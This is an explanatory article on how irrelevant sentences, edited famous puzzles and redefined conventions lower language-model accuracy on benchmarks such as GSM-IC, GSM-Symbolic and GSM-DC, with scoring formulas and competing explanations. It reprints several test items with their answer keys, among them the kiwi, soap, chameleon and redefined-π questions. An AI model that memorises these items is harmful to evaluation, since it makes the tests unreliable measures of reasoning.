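# Irrelevant Details and Reversed Premises in Benchmark Questions: How They Lower the Accuracy of Language Models

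## How the test questions are built and scored

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which researchers use to measure and compare AI systems. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer nearly every question correctly on many older benchmarks, but small changes to the questions can lower their scores. A researcher may add an irrelevant detail, change one premise of a famous puzzle, or set a rule that contradicts convention, such as a new value for π. Each change tests whether the model answers the question as written or a more familiar one that resembles it. Most of this research dates from 2023 or later, and its findings depend heavily on how researchers write the modified questions and score the answers.

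### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, developers run huge amounts of text through the network and adjust the weights so that it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) more accurately. Further training rewards useful or correct answers. The weights stay fixed while the model answers a question. It computes which tokens are likely to come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

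*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between what a model learned in training, which is stored in its weights, and the information in the prompt, which is all the text the model receives as input. These two sources agree for an ordinary question, but many of the modified questions are designed to make them disagree.

A prompt often includes exemplars, which are solved sample problems placed before the question to give the model a pattern to continue. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses one in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and a short worked solution finds that they have 12 together. In some runs, the exemplar also included an irrelevant fact (Liz has 4 peaches) but kept the same solution, which showed the model how to ignore such facts. A score on distracting questions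 therefore means little unless the reader also knows which exemplars were used.

The worked solution in the apple problem is a chain of thought, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. Because every new token depends on the text so far, the steps give the model partial results to build on. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a fairly small model to solve school arithmetic problems. The model got 20.6% of them right when it wrote out its steps, but only 5.2% when it had to give the answer directly.

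A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the effect of this training with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without this training immediately answers "sugar cube", then gives a strained explanation of how each line fits. The reasoning model considers a pencil and a candle before settling on a coffee bean.

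### The GSM8K word problems

Much of the work on distracting details starts from GSM8K, a set of school math problems that Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released with their 2021 paper. People wrote all of its roughly 8,500 problems, about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all.

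In one sample printed in that paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six. Three people drink 3 cans each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5, and the task is to find how many cans are left. They drink 22 of the 36 cans, so the answer is 14. The printed solution gives 11 because it adds an extra 3 to the number of cans drunk.

Errors like this are uncommon, but more common than the dataset's makers thought. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of problems had serious errors. *KisMATH* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, reports a similar rate, with 9 ambiguous questions and 11 wrong answers among 1,000 questions from the test set, but the check covered only questions on which a single OpenAI model disagreed with the answer key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, ran several models on 300 of the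 questions and inspected by hand each one that any model got wrong. They discarded 26 as badly written, including one in which ten cow stalls become twenty halfway through, and corrected the answer to one more. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, used a later and larger set of labels from the same project and counted 88 invalid questions out of 997.

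By early 2025, the best models scored around 95% on GSM8K, so the benchmark had about as many faulty questions as questions these models still got wrong. Faulty questions can also change how models rank. Truong and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third from the bottom to second from the top in one comparison after the faulty questions were removed.

### Three ways to modify a question

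A distractor is information that is added to a question without changing the correct answer. In one question from GSM-IC, the benchmark that Shi and colleagues made from GSM8K, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, which leaves $76. The distractor is a sentence stating that her mother's monthly rent is $10. Under three different styles of prompting, the model subtracted the rent from Lucy's balance and answered $66.

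Shi and colleagues generated the irrelevant sentences from templates with blanks for a name and a number. The sentence could be on the problem's topic or off it, such as one about someone's shoe size. The name could belong to a stranger or a relative of the main character, and the number could be close in size to those in the problem or far from them. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not change the answer, and sometimes had to reword the question. For example, in a problem where Kim plants cherry pits, adding a sentence about Kim's mother planting potatoes makes "she" ambiguous in "how many cherry saplings does she have left", so they replaced "she" with "Kim".

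A fall in accuracy on such questions measures how much extra material disrupts a solution that the model could otherwise find. It gives no evidence about memorization, because a model that recited a remembered answer to Lucy's original problem would get full marks. It also doesn't show whether the model was careless or guessed at a purpose for the extra number, which would be reasonable because textbook problems rarely include a number without one.

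Altered-premise questions reveal when a model is reciting a memorized answer. Each is a well-known problem with a small edit that changes the correct answer or makes it trivial. For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 familiar puzzles and edited each one by hand until its answer was obvious. One of the original puzzles describes an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? They cannot, but proving it takes a little thought. The three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2 when divided by 3. Each meeting takes one from two of the counts and adds two to the other, which shifts all three remainders by the same amount, so they always stay different. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two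 counts would be zero and their remainders would be equal.

Malek and colleagues changed the 13 in the chameleon puzzle to 15. The purple and yellow chameleons can now pair off until every animal is maroon, so the correct answer changes from "no" to "yes". A model that still answers "no" has probably followed the familiar version.

This explanation is only probable, because a model could go wrong in two other ways. It may be unable to solve even the easy version. Malek and colleagues tested this by rewriting 64 of their edited puzzles in new settings with the same logic. In one, the chameleons became football fans who switch clubs when they meet. Every model they tested did better on the rewritten puzzles than on the edited originals, so inability is a poor explanation for the whole gap. A model might also treat the edit as a misprint and answer the original puzzle instead. This is harder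 to rule out. The rewritten puzzles can't test it, because their unfamiliar settings give no reason to suspect a misprint.

A convention-reversing rule removes most of that doubt because the question states the change explicitly. The rule contradicts ordinary usage, and the right answer follows from it. McKenzie and colleagues ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. One winning entry has prompts such as "Redefine π as 462", followed by a question about the first digit of π. The model chooses between 4, which is correct, and 3, the answer under the usual convention.

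With only two options, guessing is right half the time, so a score of 50% may mean that the model is confused, not that convention has misled it. A score well below 50% is much stronger evidence that the model favors the default answer. Hardly anyone redefines π in practice, and a model that fails at this could still follow more ordinary instructions.

Not every test fits neatly into one of these types. Another entry in the contest inserts "not" into common-sense questions. For example, the model must complete "A beagle is *not* a type of…" with either "dog" or "pigeon". The edit is as small as the one to the chameleon puzzle and it reverses the answer, but the original questions are not famous puzzles.

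All such tests need a check that people agree with the intended answers. McKenzie and colleagues give the example that if the labels on a set of true-or-false questions were swapped, better models would score lower. Their human checkers agreed with the answer key on every sampled question about redefined symbols and on 98% of the negated ones.

### Comparing each question with its original

A score on modified questions is hard to interpret alone, because some problems are difficult even unmodified. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, one model solved 95 of 100 unmodified problems when the prompt included a worked exemplar, but only 44 of the same 100 when the prompt replaced the exemplar with an instruction to think step by step. In a paired design, researchers compare each modified question with its base problem, the original they changed. This removes the difficulty that both versions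 share from the comparison, along with much of the effect of faulty answer keys.

Psychologists used paired comparisons of this sort long before language models existed. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, asked 100 students to name colours as quickly as they could. Naming 100 coloured squares took 63.3 seconds on average. When the colours were those of the ink in conflicting colour words, such as "red" printed in blue, the practised habit of reading interfered and the time rose to 110.3 seconds, an increase of 74%. Every student did both tasks, half of them in the opposite order, to cancel out practice and fatigue. In a separate experiment, 70 students were asked to read the words and ignore the ink. Conflicting ink added only 2.3 seconds per 100 words, too little to distinguish from chance.

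Stroop called this interference. MacLeod adds in *The Stroop Effect* that people cannot ignore the word even when told to. In research on language models, interference means a drop in accuracy, or in preference for the right answer, when a learned association competes with what the question states. Some researchers have given models versions of Stroop's task, but the shared name is not evidence that interference has the same cause in people and neural networks.

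*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) is a closer precedent. It tested systems that answered questions by picking out a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly chose John Elway. Jia and Liang then added a final sentence to the paragraph about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV, and the system changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4.

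To find out why the systems failed, Jia and Liang looked only at questions that their four main systems had first answered correctly. In 96.6% of the failures, the new answer came from the added sentence, which is strong evidence that the sentence caused the error. The same filter would be a poor way to measure the size of an effect, because it keeps questions that go from right to wrong but excludes those that go from wrong to right. A system whose answers vary a little for any reason would therefore appear to get worse.

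People also answered questions about the altered paragraphs, and their score dropped from 92.6 to 79.5. Most of that drop came from the scoring method rather than from distraction. The method tried up to five added sentences for each question and kept the worst result, and even a careful reader occasionally makes a mistake in five attempts. With a single added sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2.

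### Micro, macro and normalized accuracy

The same arithmetic governs the scores that Shi and colleagues defined for GSM-IC. Suppose that there are n base problems, that the first has k₁ modified versions of which the model answers c₁ correctly, and so on up to kₙ and cₙ. Micro accuracy is the share of all modified questions answered correctly:

micro accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) ÷ (k₁ + k₂ + … + kₙ)

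Macro accuracy is the share of base problems for which every modified version is answered correctly, so that one error among forty versions counts as much as forty:

macro accuracy = (number of base problems with cᵢ = kᵢ) ÷ n

Normalized accuracy divides either score by the model's accuracy on the unmodified base problems:

normalized accuracy = (micro or macro accuracy) ÷ (base accuracy)

A model with 77.5% micro accuracy and 94% base accuracy has a normalized micro accuracy of 77.5/94, or 82.4%. Dividing by base accuracy adjusts for base problems that the model could not solve anyway, but because it uses totals, it doesn't show which questions changed from right to wrong.

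Macro accuracy can be low even for a reliable model. If a model has a 95% chance of answering each version of a problem correctly, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all 40 versions right is 0.95^40, or about 13%. This chance depends strongly on the number of versions, so macro scores from benchmarks with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

| Chance on each version | All of 10 versions right | All of 40 versions right |
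|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 67% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% |
| 77.5% | 8% | 0.004% |

The 77.5% in the last row is a real result. Shi and colleagues drew 4,000 modified questions from 100 base problems, about 40 for each, and an OpenAI model of the time reached 77.5% micro accuracy with one style of prompting. Its macro accuracy was 18%, meaning that it answered every version correctly for 18 of the 100 base problems. The errors cluster on certain problems, though far from completely. If they had been independent and equally likely on every question, the model would have answered every version correctly for essentially none of the base problems. If it had got each base problem either entirely right or entirely wrong, macro accuracy would also have been 77.5%.

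Errors can cluster simply because some problems are harder than others, even if no error leads to another. The Rasch model, a standard tool of educational testing that Truong and colleagues apply to benchmarks, describes such differences in difficulty. It gives the chance of a correct answer as 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − z)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and z is the question's difficulty. For illustration, suppose θ − z is 6 for every version of a fifth of the base problems and 1 for the rest. The chances of a correct answer are then 99.75% and 73%. If errors are independent, micro accuracy is 78% and macro accuracy is 18%, almost exactly the reported figures, though other mixtures of difficulty would also fit.

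Problems that were already too hard for the model don't explain most of the clustering. The model had solved 94 of the 100 problems in their original form. With 40 versions of each problem, the other six could account for at most 240 of its roughly 900 errors, so at least 660 were on problems it had solved without the extra sentence.

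## Three explanations of the errors

Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks double Friday's number, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". How many kiwis does he have? The smaller kiwis still count, so the answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) prints the answers of two models, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Both correctly worked out 88 for Sunday, then subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

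Neither model gave a reason why small kiwis shouldn't count. o1-mini, an early reasoning model, wrote only that the five had to be subtracted from Sunday's total. Researchers have explained such errors in three ways. The model may have copied a solution pattern from its training data, a learned association may have outweighed the information in the question, or the question itself may have misled a sensible reader. Each of these would produce the answer 185, so the kiwi question alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

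### Copied solution patterns

Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that models imitate solution steps from their training data. Many school problems mention that some items in a group are broken, eaten or sold, and the solution subtracts them. A sentence about five smaller kiwis resembles these problems, so the model writes a subtraction. The team also found that models tended to turn the word "discount" into a multiplication whatever the context.

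This is more than reciting a stored answer, since the training data doesn't have to contain Oliver or his kiwis. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that models can match fairly abstract steps to a new question, but deny that this is logical reasoning, which they define as using logical steps to reach a novel goal. They suggest that irrelevant details cause so much trouble because the problems in the training data probably contained only the information needed to solve them, so models were rarely trained to ignore a number.

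Part of the evidence in GSM-Symbolic comes from questions without irrelevant details. The paper turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and filled each one with new names and numbers 50 times, producing 50 sets of 100 questions. The same steps solve every version of a problem, so according to the paper, a model that reasons should score about the same on each set. But the best and worst scores of Google's Gemma2-9B were more than 12 percentage points apart, and those of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini were around 15 points apart. Changing the numbers affected scores more than changing the names. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original GSM8K questions was on the high side of the range, as would be expected if some of those questions had leaked into the training data.

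The spread between sets is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly. Its score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 4 points from luck alone, and the best and worst of 50 such scores will typically be about 18 points apart. The high scores on the original questions are harder to attribute to luck, but all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, most models would have scored higher on them.

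Studies that alter the premises of better-known problems support the copying explanation. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) and *Recitation over Reasoning* (2025) both describe models that give the usual solution to a problem after an edit has made that solution wrong.

From results like these, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesized much more broadly that current language models are "not capable of genuine logical reasoning". Whether or not this was true in 2024, it is false of the best systems now. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts it among dozens of open problems that AI systems, or people with heavy AI assistance, had solved in a few months. In October, Quanta Magazine's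 *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) had reported on an AI proof of a weaker version, which human experts had already worked through. Proving an open conjecture is a novel goal by Mirzadeh and colleagues' definition, and the training data contained no finished proof to copy.

A system may be able to reason but not do so on a particular question, because a familiar pattern supplies an answer first. This claim is narrower and still plausible. *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common-sense brainteasers, explains its models' failures this way, saying that they have the relevant knowledge but don't apply it in context. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a system can do on a problem that obviously needs hard work, but not how it handles a short question that looks routine.

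### Competition between associations and the question

The prompt and the weights both affect how likely each next token is, whereas "copying" suggests that the model follows either the question or the pattern. The words about smaller kiwis can make subtraction more likely, while the rest of the question makes it less likely. On this view, the result depends on which influence is stronger.

Researchers often measure such a contest in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. Zero means that both answers are equally likely. Suppose that 190 and 185 are the only possible answers and that the model's grasp of the count favours 190, the correct one, by log-odds of 3. The model then has a 95% chance of answering correctly. If its grasp of the count stays the same but the association between "smaller" and subtraction favours 185 by 1, the log-odds fall to 2 and the chance to 88%.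 If the association favours 185 by 4, the log-odds fall to −1 and the chance to 27%.

A competing influence can therefore make a model break a rule it understands, or weaken its preference for the right answer without changing the answer. In *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, Wang (2026) gave a small Google model a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then had it complete a sentence with a word related to "doctor". The model favoured "forest" over the usual associate, "hospital", by log-odds of about 8. With the neutral word "class" in place of "doctor", the figure was almost 17. The familiar meaning of "doctor" roughly halved the model's margin, but a test that counts only right answers would have shown no effect.

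In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) attribute this kind of pull to the fact that models learn by predicting text. They therefore expected accuracy to be higher when the task, the input or the correct output is common, even if a fixed rule determines the answer. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, decoded messages in the same simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one.

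In a later cipher experiment, *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) compared GPT-4's intermediate steps with its final answers. The model decoded words one letter at a time and wrote down each letter. If the correct word is STAZ, it may write S, T, A and Z and then give STAY as its answer. Joining up the letters GPT-4 had written would generally have scored higher than its final answers did, and the gap was largest for improbable words. Switching to a more common word can help when that word is the right answer, because it can correct a mistake in the steps. Copying alone is a poor explanation of errors like STAY, because the model applied the rule correctly and went wrong only when it put the letters together.

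Training models to reason at length reduces this effect but doesn't necessarily remove it. OpenAI's o1 did better than earlier models on the tasks from *Embers of Autoregression*, but McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that it was still more accurate on common examples and tasks than on rare ones, and that it needed fewer reasoning tokens on the common ones.

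These experiments all give the model an explicit rule to follow, but the kiwi question has no rule stating that small kiwis count. Only the ordinary meaning of "how many" works against the model's tendency to subtract them.

### A cooperative reading of the question

A person might reasonably wonder why anyone would mention the small kiwis. The British philosopher Paul Grice built a theory of conversation around this kind of thought. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005), its central idea is the cooperative principle, that each contribution to a conversation should be what the shared purpose requires at that point. Grice divided this principle into more specific maxims. Speakers should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, try to say what is true, be clear, and be relevant.

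Listeners rely on these maxims to work out what a speaker has left unsaid. If a driver mentions being low on gas and the passenger replies that there is a station around the corner, the driver will infer that the station is open, because the reply would otherwise be pointless. Grice called this kind of inference a conversational implicature. Listeners draw such inferences even when a reply seems to change the subject. Davies (2000) gives the example of someone who is asked whether there is another pint of milk and answers that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The listener infers that there is no milk left and that the speaker will buy some.

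A reader who applies the maxim of relevance to the Oliver question will expect the five small kiwis to affect the total somehow. The word "but" strengthens that expectation because it seems to introduce an exception to the doubling. The reader might conclude that Oliver threw the small ones away, or that only full-sized fruit counts, and answer 185. The literal answer is still 190, but on this view the model's error is about the writer's intention, and its reasoning is otherwise sound.

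The conventions of school mathematics have the same effect on readers. Oxford University Press' *The word on arithmetic* treats the word problem as a genre in which readers expect every number to matter. In its example, two cars are 300 miles apart on a highway with a speed limit of 65 miles per hour. The limit does not help to work out their speeds, but a reader who trusts the genre may try to use it. *Word problems*, a review of research on what makes such problems difficult, reports that extra information lowers pupils' accuracy because they believe they should use all the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues assume that training problems rarely contain unnecessary information. They see this as a source of blind copying, but it also gives a reader good reason to expect that a number matters.

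Boguraev, Lipkin and colleagues (2024) defend this sensitivity more generally in *Models Can and Should Embrace the Communicative Nature of Human-Generated Math*. They argue that people write mathematics for other people, so its wording conveys intentions that the logic alone does not. They suggest that a model's response to logically unnecessary information may be a strength rather than a flaw.

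In one experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write word problems for pairs of equivalent equations, one in forward order and one reversed, and then extract an equation from each problem. It recovered the equation in its original order 52% of the time and in the reverse order only 0.2% of the time. In another experiment, they tested whether four small models assigned a higher probability to mathematical rules and proofs in their natural order than in other, logically equivalent orders. The probabilities clearly favored the natural order in nine of ten examples, and largely still did when emojis replaced the variable names. Expert mathematicians also expect such orders. These results show that models pick up conventions that a purely symbolic program would ignore, but not that a model subtracts small kiwis because it has inferred something about the writer.

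Following a convention can also lead to plain mistakes. *The word on arithmetic* describes a study in which 97 first- and second-graders read that there are 26 sheep and 10 goats on a ship and were asked the captain's age. Seventy-six of them used the numbers to produce an age. The children probably assumed that the numbers could be used to solve the problem, as is usually true in school, but their answers were not reasonable readings of the question. The kiwi question falls somewhere between the captain question and the gas station example, and researchers can find out where by asking careful adults what they think it means.

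They can also change the wording. A speaker can cancel an implicature without contradiction, as the passenger would by adding that the station may be closed. Similarly, they could add to the question that Oliver keeps every kiwi he picks. This leaves the answer at 190 but removes the suggestion that the small kiwis don't count, so a cooperative reader should no longer subtract them.

### What each explanation predicts

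| Explanation | Prediction | How to test it with the kiwi question |
|---|---|---|
| Models copy solution patterns | Errors track familiarity with the original problem or its solution | Keep the logic but use an unfamiliar setting and wording |
| Associations compete with the question | Errors grow smoothly with the strength of the association or cue | Replace "a bit smaller" with "bruised", then "rotten", and state each time that every kiwi counts |
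| The questions are at fault | Errors vanish once ambiguous questions are removed | Keep only versions whose meaning careful readers agree on |

If models copy, their wrong answers should also match the answer to the familiar version. This is easier to check with a famous puzzle than with the kiwi question, which may not be based on a single original. The football-fan version of the chameleon puzzle tests this. Malek and colleagues found that models did better when the settings of their puzzles were changed, which supports the copying explanation.

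The prediction about competing influences has a more exact form. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, studied questions in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, points to the wrong action because of an unstated requirement. Let d be the strength of the cue and s(d) the log-odds of the tempting action over the alternative. If the requirement fully controls the decision, s(d) stays below zero whenever the requirement applies, however strong the cue. If it is only one influence among several, then approximately

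s(d) with the requirement = s(d) without it + δ

where δ is a roughly constant negative shift. The model then chooses correctly only when the cue is weak enough for the shift to outweigh it.

A smooth curve in average accuracy would not establish this, because the average over many questions would change gradually even if the model switched abruptly from reasoning to copying at a different cue strength for each question. Measuring the probabilities of the two answers on a single question as the cue gets stronger avoids this problem.

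A 2026 rerun of the irrelevant-detail experiment found that almost all of the loss in accuracy disappeared once ambiguous questions were removed. This result fits both the ambiguity explanation and the association explanation, because removing an ambiguous question can also remove a strong cue to subtract. A question about rotten kiwis, for example, is more ambiguous than one about small kiwis and very likely more strongly associated with subtraction. A more informative test would keep the rotten kiwis and state that the total includes them. If ambiguity was the whole cause, the errors should disappear. If associations compete with the question, some errors should remain, or at least the model's margin in favour of 190 should be smaller than with an unremarkable detail.

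Copying and competition are largely compatible explanations. Familiarity is one thing that strengthens an association, and a strong enough association will look like copying. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* attributes GPT-4's performance on ciphers to a mixture of probability, memorization and noisy reasoning. Faulty questions can also account for some errors alongside both, since a benchmark may contain some questions that mislead sensible readers and others that are clear.

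The conflict arises only if someone claims that faulty questions explain every error. Model errors on questions whose meaning people agree about would disprove that claim. The question that redefines π is a good candidate, because its rule is explicit and human checkers agreed with the answer key. The kiwi question gives no rule about small fruit, so it leaves much more room for a reasonable misreading.

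## How much irrelevant sentences lower accuracy

Estimates of how much irrelevant sentences lower accuracy range from no measurable drop to about 40 percentage points. The drop depends on what the sentences are about, how many there are, how long the solution is, and which model is tested. GSM-IC, the benchmark with the sentence about the rent of Lucy's mother, provided the first detailed measurements in 2023. The models tested on it are now obsolete, but few later tests have controlled the content of the irrelevant sentences as carefully.

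### The GSM-IC results

Shi and colleagues took 1,000 problems from the GSM8K training set and kept 100 that a model could solve with at least one style of prompting. Sixty of these take two steps to solve, and the rest take up to seven. They inserted one irrelevant sentence just before the final question of each problem. Their templates produced 58,052 modified problems, and they used a random 4,000 of these to limit the cost.

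Most of the tests used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 and one of four styles of prompting. Chain-of-thought prompting shows the model one example problem with a worked solution. Least-to-most prompting has the model list subproblems and solve them in order. In program prompting, the model writes a short Python program, which a computer runs. The fourth style gives no example, only an instruction to think step by step.

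| Style of prompting | Base problems | Modified questions (micro) | Modified questions (macro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 6.0% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 18.0% |
| Program | 83.0% | 54.4% | 5.0% |
| Step-by-step instruction only | 44.0% | 29.0% | 1.0% |

With chain of thought, one irrelevant sentence lowered accuracy by 22.6 points, and the model solved every tested version of only 6 of the 100 problems. A second OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, had more training in following instructions and lost less accuracy. Its accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.4% with chain of thought and from 81.0% to 76.3% with least-to-most prompting.

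The choice of base problems probably exaggerates these losses. With the same chain-of-thought prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the 100 base problems but only 60.3% of a broader set of GSM8K problems, partly because the researchers had picked base problems that models got right. As with Jia and Liang's filter, this selection means that accuracy would drop somewhat even after a harmless change. Testing a control version with neutral rewording would measure that drop.

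Comparisons between kinds of added sentence mostly avoid this difficulty, because all the versions come from the same 100 problems. With chain of thought, the model answered 63.1% of questions correctly when the added sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. Names mattered less, with accuracy of 68.3% when the sentence mentioned someone connected to a character in the problem, such as Jeanne's father, and 76.6% when it mentioned a stranger. The size of the number in the sentence mattered least. Accuracy was 70.2% when it was within a factor of ten of a number in the problem or its solution and 74.6% otherwise.

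"On-topic" sentences may be only loosely related to the problem. In one problem, Jeanne needs tickets for a Ferris wheel, a roller coaster and bumper cars, and the on-topic sentence is that her neighbor rides 8 kilometers to the bus station every day. Both involve riding, but the neighbor's trip has nothing to do with tickets, so a sensible reader would be unlikely to think it affected the answer. The extra loss of accuracy from such sentences is therefore more consistent with competition between associations than with the model assuming that every sentence is relevant.

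Another problem shows how varied the errors can be. Maria buys an $8 bar of soap that lasts two months. How much will she spend on soap in a year? She needs six bars, so the answer is $48, and the model got this right with chain of thought. The researchers then added that every 10 months, Maria's neighbor buys a new shampoo and moisturizer. Three styles of prompting now gave three different wrong answers:

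- With least-to-most prompting, the model decided that Maria buys soap every 10 months. It calculated $80 for each 10-month period, multiplied by 12 and answered $960.
- With chain of thought, it repeated the sentence about the neighbor but never used the 10. It then charged Maria for a bar every month and answered $96.
- With program prompting, it multiplied 2 months by 12 to get 24 bars and answered $192.

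Only the first solution uses the neighbor's number. The other two are wrong about how long a bar of soap lasts, which the extra sentence doesn't change. A reader who thought the neighbor's shopping mattered would still have no reason to think Maria buys soap every month, so a misleading question doesn't explain these two errors well.

### Instructions, exemplars and voting

Shi and colleagues also tried three ways to make the model less distractible without retraining it. The first added an instruction before the exemplar: "Feel free to ignore irrelevant information given in the questions." The second used the exemplar with the distractor about Liz's peaches. The third sampled 20 solutions to each question, with some randomness, and took the most common answer.

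| Method (code-davinci-002) | Chain of thought, micro | Chain of thought, macro | Least-to-most, micro | Least-to-most, macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 72.4% | 6% | 77.5% | 18% |
| Instruction to ignore | 77.8% | 15% | 80.6% | 25% |
| Exemplar with a distractor | 76.8% | 14% | 80.7% | 28% |
| Both of these | 78.1% | 17% | 82.8% | 28% |
| Vote over 20 samples, plain prompt | 88.1% | 30% | 93.4% | 45% |

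The instruction removed about a fifth of the errors with chain of thought. If the model had used the extra number only because numbers in a problem usually have a purpose, explicit permission to ignore it should have helped more. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because models of that period often followed instructions poorly. Neither the instruction nor the distracting exemplar did much harm on ordinary GSM8K problems, where chain-of-thought accuracy stayed between 58.8% and 60.3%.

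Using four exemplars instead of one raised accuracy on ordinary GSM8K problems from 60.3% to 66.3%. But when the prompt also included the instruction, the three extra exemplars lowered accuracy from 76.0% to 70.6% on modified questions that take more than two steps. Shi and colleagues suggest that the model had overfitted to the exemplars, none of which contained irrelevant information.

Voting among 20 sampled solutions helped most. At least one sample was correct for 99.7% of the modified questions, so the extra sentence rarely kept the model from ever finding the right solution. However, a model could reach that figure with only a 25% chance of success on each independent attempt. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, and it still failed on at least one version of more than half of the base problems.

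### More distractors and longer solutions

GSM-IC adds only one sentence to each problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varies the number with GSM-DC, a benchmark that uses a program to generate problems from scratch. Each problem starts as a graph whose nodes are quantities, with an arrow from one quantity to another if the second depends on the first. The arrows never form a loop, so the quantities can always be worked out in some order. The program picks a path of quantities that leads to the answer, adds other quantities that the answer doesn't depend on, and turns the graph into sentences with fixed wording.

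In one example, the problem is to find how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has. The Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The steps give 3, 4 and 16. The benchmark keeps only the remainder after dividing by 5, to prevent additional errors from large numbers, so the answer is 1.

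The problem also contains two distractors. One gives the number of T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. The other defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets on the Arts Campus as the sum of the three quantities on the solution path. A solver could compute this sum but doesn't need it to answer the question. The wording is unnatural but leaves little room for reasonable misreading, because each sentence defines one quantity and the question names the quantity to find.

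GSM-DC scores the written solution as well as the final answer. Step accuracy counts a solution as correct only if every equation is right and uses quantities that the model has already defined. Path accuracy counts a solution as correct if it includes every necessary quantity and no unnecessary ones, even if the arithmetic is wrong. A model that calculates the unnecessary number of Seafood Supermarkets therefore fails on path accuracy, even if it gives the correct answer of 1. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy on the final answer stayed relatively high, so their step scores are not comparable with the GSM-IC percentages, which measure final answers.

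The researchers tested six models on problems with two to five steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. At five steps, the step accuracy of xAI's Grok-3-Beta fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Both models failed most of these problems even with one distractor, so much of the difficulty must come from the length of the solution or the strict scoring.

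Yang and colleagues describe the effect of adding distractors with a power law. If m is the number of distractors and E(m) is the error rate, then approximately

E(m) = E(1) × m^δ

where the exponent δ depends on the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, they report a δ of about 0.11 at two steps and 0.49 at five. Doubling the number of distractors would then multiply the error rate by 1.08 at two steps and by 1.40 at five, so distractors would do much more harm in longer solutions.

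The larger exponent doesn't fit the reported step accuracies. Grok-3-Beta's error rate at five steps was 57% with one distractor. With fifteen, the formula gives an impossible 57% × 15^0.49, or about 215%. The actual error rate was 81%, which implies an exponent of about 0.13, hardly more than the exponent for two steps. Longer problems may still lose more percentage points because their error rates are higher to begin with, but the fitted exponents are poor evidence that distractors and depth compound each other. In GSM-IC, depth made little consistent difference. On modified questions, accuracy for problems with more than two steps was slightly lower than for shorter ones under chain of thought (70.8% against 73.5%) but higher under least-to-most prompting (81.5% against 74.9%).

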